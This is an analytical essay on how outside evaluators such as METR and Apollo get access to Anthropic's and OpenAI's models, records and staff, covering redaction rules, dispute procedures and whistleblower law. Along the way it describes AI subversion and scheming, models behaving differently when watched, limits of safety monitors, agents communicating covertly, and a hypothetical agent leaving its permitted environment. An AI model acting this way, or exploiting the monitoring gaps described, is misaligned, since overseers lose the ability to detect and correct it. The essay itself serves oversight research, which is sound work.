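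As Amodei promised, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. A year earlier, OpenAI's standard contract excerpts required written approval for any research publication and made the contract confidential.

Most of Anthropic's partners do not have these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. The third adds employee-like access, which METR has. SecureBio, on the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic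 will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards. Work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage, and in October Anthropic was still in talks with Hugging Face.

METR has since published two reviews of sections of the August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These probably continue its earlier work rather than being the first results of the embedded team, because METR describes both as external reviews and reviewed the February edition in the same way in May. METR has promised a report on the embedded team's work that will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations.

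### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* covered Anthropic's programme in October, before OpenAI had presented a plan of its own. OpenAI's four agreements followed a month later. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessor's team.

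Apollo Research has published the fullest terms. It had already tested OpenAI's models from outside the company, most recently in July, when it checked GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Now six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. The start date is unknown, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, and the full assessment cannot finish before mid-March 2027.

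Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert, that strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the first three claims hold, subversion is probably rare, and if the fourth holds, someone should notice if it occurs anyway.

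In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, some of them unreleased, and checkpoints from training. It will also provide relevant training data, evaluation results, records of its interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. Apollo will get the tools and computing power to run its own tests and can talk to researchers whom OpenAI has cleared. The Geek adds that Apollo will see only part of the source code.

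The claim about internal use will be the hardest to support, because it requires showing that no subversion occurred in anything the models have done. If Apollo reads only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, it can show that the monitors caught no subversion, but it can't learn what they missed. For that it would need a random sample of unflagged activity, much as METR sampled the message board in August. The published list for the first stage neither mentions nor rules out such a sample.

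OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on three grounds: technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. Intellectual property is the broadest ground. Apollo's first claim concerns how OpenAI trains its models, which is among OpenAI's most valuable secrets.

Different rules apply to material Apollo has seen. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Anything it learned only by talking to employees needs independent confirmation or a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and its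 effect. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess, so it can tell readers about material it never received.

These publication terms are much better than those of the summer pilot. A report could still be published with its conclusions but without most of the evidence. But readers would know that evidence had been removed, and they would have Apollo's view of how much it mattered.

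METR's agreement covers two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records for that run. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz, quoting OpenAI, reports that the second assessment is another test of OpenAI's monitoring and that the two sides had agreed to it only preliminarily.

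Transluce will study the evaluations OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training and look for what they miss, according to ITPro. It will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will embed specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to fix a training run doesn't inform the public about how it went.

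### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Dates and team | Systems and records | Working conditions | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Covers February and March; published 19 May | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information on their use, alignment and monitoring | One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic | Private report to each company, which approved the non-public evidence in the public one |
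| Hugging Face inquiry (OpenAI) | Six days between 29 July and 16 August; three people | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | On site; data on request; interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except scope and terms; reviewers could flag important cuts |
| Monitoring pilot (OpenAI) | 21 July to 11 August; two people | Internal code and documentation | Accompanied on site; OpenAI devices that stayed there | 61 pages for OpenAI, a summary for the public; no independent disclosure of redactions |
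| METR at Anthropic | Announced 15 October; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Office space and company hardware | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Under way in October | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Narrow investigation on the first tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
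| Apollo at OpenAI | Signed 16 November; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; part of the source code | Works within OpenAI, which can withhold material on three grounds | Two reports; no redaction merely for an unfavourable finding; Apollo can explain the effect of cuts |
| METR at OpenAI | Signed 16 November | Samples from one large training run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
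| Transluce at OpenAI | Signed 16 November | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers only | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Signed 16 November | Model internals during training runs | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The terms come from what the parties have announced, and the contracts may contain exceptions that neither side mentioned.

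### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November agreements fall far short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. The assessors may also discuss company information only with approved colleagues, and both restrictions would be unusual for an employee.

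Slack messages are more likely than the documents on Apollo's list to show whether an engineer raised an alarm and what her manager replied. The listed documents show what OpenAI's models did and how its systems responded. Much of the case against Altman in 2023 rested on Slack messages that Sutskever had collected.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, made a related complaint. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if the auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a grievance against the company, but he was also its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows firsthand what reviewers ask for and what they get.

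Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out a footnote to OpenAI's announcement in which the company acknowledges that METR's alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code.

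OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and to share what it learns, so that the industry can agree on good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking the safety claims at issue.

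Ahmad's approach has some merit. Six people with four months and four defined claims to check may well learn more than they would with employee-like access and no particular question, and readers can check afterwards whether they did what they set out to do. Large companies also limit what their own staff can open, so "employee-like" access never meant access to everything.

The lack of a standard for embedded evaluations is a weaker defence, because Altman promised the access of an employee, and OpenAI can be judged against that. METR had spelled out in October what such access would mean for an evaluator, and Anthropic had by then given six people access modelled on that of its risk teams, also without a standard to follow. On the announced terms, OpenAI has not done what Altman said it would.

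Whether access will deepen is harder to judge. OpenAI's record since July gives some grounds for hope. It extended reviewers' time on the Hugging Face inquiry from two days to six when they found gaps, and it gave Apollo the right to explain redactions, which METR and Redwood had lacked in the pilot. These changes let reviewers examine and describe the material OpenAI picked more thoroughly, but didn't let them choose the material. OpenAI has said that further embedded engagements will follow this first phase, and the term to look for in those agreements is one that gives evaluators the same access as a named team.

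## How do the two sides negotiate what is opened and what stays secret?

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their autumn 2026 terms with evaluators in private, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* gave the first account of the talks in October. In September, Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

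The companies may well have meant what they said in September. But a promise of editorial independence is easy to keep until someone has to decide whether a particular paragraph about a training method can go into a public report.

### What the developer fears

The companies' fear of leaks to rivals is reasonable, because few organisations do this work and by November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk, a harder problem that neither measure would solve. For example, a reviewer needs to know how a developer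 rewards a model during training to tell whether the training rewarded deception, but a rival could copy that method.

Developers also fear security breaches. Every outside computer that holds details of a model is another target for thieves, and a published account of gaps in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for remote evaluations that go beyond a model's outputs. They want these safeguards to protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data.

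Lawyers raise two more concerns. A company that shows legal advice to an outsider may lose legal privilege over it, and an opponent in court could then demand it. A reviewer's findings could also help someone sue. California's suit accuses OpenAI of an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, ITPro reports. The state can demand incident reports and staff messages anyway, but a reviewer's report would show the state's lawyers where to look. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government document, lists liability first among the three main risks of outside access.

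Developers rarely mention embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, but it must matter to companies that may soon sell shares to the public. Good terms let a developer protect trade secrets, security and legal advice without letting it hide whatever looks bad.

### What the reviewer needs

Apollo Research argues that testing the final model will not be enough to assess scheming. It proposes assessing the whole training run, which could cover checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. To learn how staff responded, a reviewer would look at their messages and meeting notes.

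In its autumn proposals, METR asks for similarly broad access. To evaluate unreleased models, it wants access to the company's simulation tools and training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To investigate incidents, it wants to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

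Reviewers also need raw evidence, because summaries and staged tests can both mislead. In August Transluce reported that models adapt to who they believe they are talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously and reason at greater length. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not believe it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so reviewers need records of ordinary use as well as the freedom to run tests.

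The two sides also negotiate the auditor's freedom to report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Confidentiality clauses like those in OpenAI's earlier contracts can make that difficult.

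Bucknall and colleagues point out that reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret. Some of the 2026 terms require reviewers to write these questions on the developer's computers, so they have to trust the developer not to look. The agreement should therefore bar staff who train the models from opening the reviewers' files.

### The published positions

In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, which include time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four subjects that OpenAI wants assessors to cover: its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use), its critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misalignment.

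Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some of them also belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members wrote the AEF-1 standard.

| Position | Access | Control of findings | Other conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's principles | Proportionate to agreed claims, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits | Assessors control their findings; OpenAI protects sensitive information | Both sides agree scope before testing; assessors disclose methods and conflicts; OpenAI gets time to fix problems | Reuters, Punto Informatico, Constantin |
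| Anthropic in October | Comparable to an employee's | Evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports by new evaluators | Reuters, Tom's Guide |
| Evaluators' public letter | Broad access to AI companies | Evaluators control their findings independently | Protection from retaliation; no other significant business with the company under review | Reuters, Tom's Guide |
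| SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | Pre-release versions as close as possible to the product, with its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards | SecureBio publishes its own reports when it thinks transparency requires them | Sufficient resources for the assessment | SecureBio |

Everyone now accepts on paper that evaluators should control their findings, at least once the developer knows about them. The larger disagreement is over access. "Broad" and "proportionate" access could mean the same set of files or very different ones, and the developer will decide which files are included unless the contract names someone else to do it.

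Redaction is the other weak point. Some of it is necessary, since no developer could responsibly let a reviewer publish the details of an unrepaired security hole. Chiodo therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a developer that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", so the contract has to settle who decides what is redacted and by what test.

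Evaluators also weaken their position by bargaining separately. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors. A developer that can choose its reviewers can favour those who ask for the least. Shared minimum terms help only if evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet them, which is hard for a small organisation that wants to see an important model before release.

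### Bargaining before anyone knows what the records contain

Evaluators have more bargaining power before the developer has anything to hide. Suppose a developer would gain 10 points of public trust by signing an access agreement, but would lose 100 if a reviewer published a damaging record. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that next year's incident files will contain such a record, its expected loss is 5 points, which is less than the gain, so it should sign. If its managers instead decide a year later, after reading the files, they will still sign if the files are harmless. But if they have found a damaging record, the expected loss is now 100 points, and they will refuse or try to exclude the month it covers.

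These numbers are invented, and real companies don't calculate so neatly. But a reviewer who negotiates access after an incident will tend to get the fullest access where there is least to find. Outsiders will also struggle to interpret any limit the developer asks for, as they did with the dates OpenAI chose for the Hugging Face inquiry. The contract would have prevented this doubt if it had already fixed a rule, such as opening all records from 30 days before the first unauthorised action to 30 days after the last.

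The argument is weaker for records that already exist, because the developer knows much more than the reviewer about what is in them. OpenAI signed its November agreements after a summer of incidents, so it was partly bargaining over files it already held. Setting terms early may also lead engineers to write blander incident reports, because they expect outsiders to read them, and managers may prefer to talk rather than write things down.

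One objection is that early terms have to be vague, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo ran into this problem within three weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement promised "relevant" code and data. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that by his account OpenAI took the assessment to cover only part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis. Nightingale's researchers expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

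Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that assessors had OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But if Meinke described the offer correctly, part of one training run seems unlikely to settle two of Apollo's four claims, which concern what models did during internal use and whether anyone would detect reasoning about subversion.

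Chen also said he was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. This bears on another objection to early terms, that the stronger party can reopen them. Evaluators thought they had an agreement in November, but in December OpenAI still considered the scope negotiable. OpenAI had, however, announced that it would be. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "scoping and iteration" among OpenAI's protocols. Adjusting the scope during a review is sensible, because reviewers learn what to ask for as they work, but the developer can also use the adjustments to narrow the review.

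Neither objection is a reason to wait, because the developer will still be the stronger party later and will by then also know what is in the files. But the objections show that early terms should consist mainly of procedures. The parties can't predict which log will matter in 18 months, but they can decide who must answer a request for it, how quickly, and on what grounds it may be refused. They can also agree that existing access continues until both sign a change, and that the reviewer may publish any change to the scope.

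### Rules that can settle a disagreement

The parties can begin with a schedule, a list of record types with an access level for each. This lets them argue about kinds of document instead of about one awkward file. A simple schedule might look like this:

| Record type | Access level |
|---|---|
| Test results and risk assessments | The reviewer keeps copies |
| Incident reports, monitoring logs and a count of all alerts | The reviewer searches and reads them on site, and takes notes |
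| A random sample of activity that no monitor flagged | The reviewer draws the sample and reads it on site |
| Model checkpoints | The reviewer runs tests through the developer's systems; the weights stay there |
| Training code, reward rules and model architecture | Named reviewers read them on a locked machine without taking notes away |
| Board papers and staff messages about safety | The reviewer searches on site, after someone outside the management under review removes private matters |
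| Legal advice | Closed, but the developer must supply the underlying facts from other records |

The schedule also needs a rule for records that nobody thought to list, since these will often be the interesting ones. If unlisted records are closed by default, the developer benefits from every omission. A fairer rule would give a new kind of record the same access level as the most similar kind on the list.

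When reviewers read records on site, as METR and Redwood did in the monitoring pilot, no copy leaves the building for a rival to steal or a litigant to demand. But the reviewer can't use her own software or get help from colleagues elsewhere, and the developer's computers may record every search she makes. A manager who could read that record would know what she suspected, so the contract should let the security team check it for signs of theft and bar everyone else from seeing it.

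The two sides next agree on a closed list of grounds for withholding records. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has three, including the protection of intellectual property, and UA.News reports that OpenAI also agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a developer can nearly always cite another reason. Almost everything an AI company writes is its intellectual property, so including that ground without a test would let the developer withhold almost anything. A stricter agreement would limit it to passages that a competitor could use to reproduce a method that is not already public. Even then, the developer should first move the passage to a more restrictive access level, and withhold it only if that would not be enough.

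The reviewer then needs a log of refused requests. Each entry would give the date, a description of the record, the ground for refusal, the person who decided, and whether the developer had offered part of the record instead. American litigants already do something similar when they list the documents they withhold as privileged. The log should include requests that the developer calls out of scope and those that nobody answers within, say, five working days. Otherwise the developer could avoid an entry by ignoring a request or calling it out of scope. If Apollo and OpenAI had kept a log that both could publish, Meinke could have pointed to an entry in December, or Chen could have pointed to the lack of one.

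Access agreements need a deadline for publishing evaluators' reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a nonprofit's survey of AI companies, lists several publication arrangements for companies to choose from. In the least restrictive, evaluators publish without approval once the model is out. In the most restrictive, the company reviews the report and publishes it itself. In between, evaluators publish after a company review and possible redactions. This middle arrangement depends heavily on how long the review can take, because without a limit a developer can hold a report back until interest in the model has faded.

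Separate deadlines for redactions and repairs would help. The developer might have 15 working days to request redactions, each based on a ground on the closed list, and lose the right to request them after that. It could have longer, perhaps 90 days, to repair a security weakness, during which only the sentences describing that weakness would be withheld. OpenAI's wish for time to fix findings is reasonable on these terms, but would be much less so if one unrepaired bug could delay a whole report.

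The review should also separate confidentiality requests from comments on style. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. Some of the changes may have improved the report, but a developer that can't remove a finding might try to soften it. The reviewer should be free to ignore any comment that does not correct a fact or cite a listed ground.

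The parties can name a neutral person in the contract to settle the disputes that remain, before either side knows whom the choice will favour. This might be a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the disputed passage on site and decide only whether a listed ground applies to it. Meanwhile, the reviewer could publish the rest of the report, marking where the disputed passage was left out. OpenAI's November protocols do cover "oversight and dispute resolution", but Meinke and Chen still argued in public.

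### One incident log

Suppose an agent in training reaches an outside server without permission. Engineers log the incident in 40 entries. Two record a lawyer's advice, three reproduce part of the code that rewards the agent, and one describes a server flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The other 34 contain times, alerts and engineers' comments.

The reviewer asks for the log on a Monday. On Thursday the developer refuses, claiming that the whole log is privileged because its legal department took over the file. The refusal goes into the refusal log. The reviewer answers that the closed list protects legal advice, and that an engineer's note of when an alert sounded does not become advice just because a lawyer later received it. The developer then agrees to open 38 entries. She reads 35 of them on site in the ordinary way, including the one about the server, and uses a locked machine to read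 the three that contain reward code. The two entries that contain legal advice stay closed, and the refusal log now lists only those.

The developer dislikes three points in her draft report. The first describes the flaw in the server. The second explains, with two quoted lines of code, that the training rewarded the agent for finishing a task even after it had left its permitted environment. The third quotes an engineer's comment that the same alert had sounded twice that month without anyone stopping the run.

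On the fourteenth working day, the developer asks for three redactions. The reviewer accepts the first. She agrees to withhold the description of the flaw until engineers repair the flaw or 90 days pass. She refuses to cut the engineer's comment, because the developer objects only that readers will find it misleading, and that is not on the list of accepted grounds for redaction. The developer can write a reply, which she prints beside the quoted comment.

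The developer and the reviewer cannot agree about the reward code, so the neutral third party reads it on site. He finds that a competitor could learn something from the two quoted lines but not from the sentence that explains them, so he removes only the lines. The reviewer publishes the report with a note that the developer withheld two entries as legal advice, that one security detail will be published later, and that the neutral third party removed two lines of code.

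The public learns that an alarm had sounded before and that the training rewarded the wrong thing, while the developer keeps its code and its lawyer's advice secret. But none of these steps would reveal a forty-first entry that someone had deleted before the reviewer arrived. To detect the deletion, she would have to compare the log with the monitoring system's own count of alerts, so the schedule lists that count as a record to open.

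## How can reviewers question staff without putting them at risk?

A reviewer can tell from a count of alerts that an entry is missing from an incident log, but would probably have to ask the engineer who wrote the entry to learn what it contained.

Safety records often omit events because nobody thought them worth recording. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, recounts that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were messaging one another on an improvised board, but did not understand the significance. Agent activity later crashed the service that held the board, and OpenAI unintentionally wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service. A reviewer who asked for May's incident reports might have found nothing about the messages, but could have learned about them by interviewing a member of that team.

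Interviews also show how closely a company follows its own rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A written procedure may tell engineers to pause a training run after a serious alert, but only the engineers know whether they would dare to do it in the week before a launch. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in the report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees "tell you what you're missing."

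Interviews are less reliable evidence than records. People forget dates, protect themselves and repeat what colleagues told them, and someone with a grievance may exaggerate. Reviewers should therefore use interviews mainly to find out which records to look for, and should start them early, while they can still request more files.

### OpenAI's staff rules of November 2026

Apollo has disclosed more about its rules for speaking with staff than OpenAI's other three assessors have. According to UA.News, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with people on this approved list. Infobae adds that formal conversations must be on record and that Apollo works on OpenAI's devices. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

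The rules for the other assessors are less clear. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, lists "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work" among the resources it provides, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to Von Arx, only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

The approved list is more restrictive than it looks because the assessors cannot read Slack messages, which would show a reviewer whom to interview. Apollo can therefore suggest names only if it already knows who was involved.

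OpenAI lets assessors ask to speak to more people, and says it also has a process for giving them statements about things they learned informally. It has reasonable grounds for some control, because six outsiders talking freely with hundreds of engineers could learn the design of an unreleased model without anyone intending to reveal it. Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof before it publishes what employees say, and this rule also prevents a report from presenting a rumour as fact.

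The attestation rule can expose a source. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overrode an alert during a three-person call. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, OpenAI learns that one of the three has talked. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, as it explains in a statement Mowshowitz quotes. This helps readers but does not protect the engineer. Reviewers can reduce the danger by looking for a record of the event first, and by sending attestation requests in batches that mix sensitive points with routine ones.

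The duty to involve OpenAI has a worse effect, because an employee outside the list who wants to report a problem has to accept that OpenAI will know she made contact before she has explained why. Employees on the list face less risk, but OpenAI chose them. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to hear from the employees who have the most to tell them.

Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. METR could hardly close that gap without talking to staff. The day before that announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

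### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's staff had reason to be careful with outsiders. On 1 October, six weeks before the agreements, the company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's, available in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called them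 to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the Journal's initial report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three published a letter on 8 October, and the next day OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In their note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety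 concerns, but did not say what information anyone had mishandled.

The researchers describe their outside contacts as part of their work. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own Slack as well as on Signal. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. In their letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute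 their dismissals in open letter*.

Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the problem was. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has since spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

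Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may investigate a leak of its model designs, and it may hold evidence about a former employee that it can't fairly publish. But OpenAI has dismissed someone over outside contacts before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers.

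Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its staff had too little guidance. Greenblatt was reading logs for METR's inquiry while also campaigning for limits on opaque model designs. A message to him could be about either, and an employee could easily have permission for one and not the other. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Apollo's rules are clear, but an employee who is not on the approved list now knows mainly that she should not talk.

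Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said "they are afraid to talk to third parties now", and Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of its employees. Still, an employee could be afraid to talk if she thinks it's even possible that OpenAI punished the three for talking to auditors.

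### Who the law protects

OpenAI's agreements with departing employees used to be more restrictive. They let the company cancel stock options it had already granted and required employees to stay silent. Altman said that OpenAI removed these clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reports that the silence clause was an indefinite non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had left that spring without signing, although he expected to lose his equity.

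On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports that they asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organisation with relevant expertise". They accepted that, once this channel existed, staff should try it before going public. An outside reviewer with an access agreement could serve as the independent organisation. OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, both internal.

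California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

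SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a private evaluator. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive, and the act might cover that conversation if he reasonably believed that the designs posed the kind of danger it covers. It would almost certainly not cover his messages to Greenblatt. California's general whistleblower law has a similar gap, because it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking only if they are made to public bodies or to people inside the company with authority over the matter.

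Federal securities law prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied this rule to private companies as well as listed ones. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC imposed the fine even though it knew of no witness whom the statement had stopped from reporting to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule.

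A safety problem becomes a securities matter only in some cases, such as when the company has misled investors about it. So an engineer who thinks a monitoring system is weak may have nothing to report to the SEC.

California law also limits non-disparagement clauses. An employer cannot use one in an exit agreement to stop a person from disclosing workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. The clause may still stop her from disclosing a lawful but reckless decision to release a model.

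| Who hears the employee | What protects her | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53, if her job concerns critical safety risks | Covers only catastrophic danger and breaches of the act |
| The SEC | The rule against gagging agreements and a ban on retaliation | Covers only possible securities violations |
| A superior or internal investigator | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law | Covers only those dangers and suspected lawbreaking |
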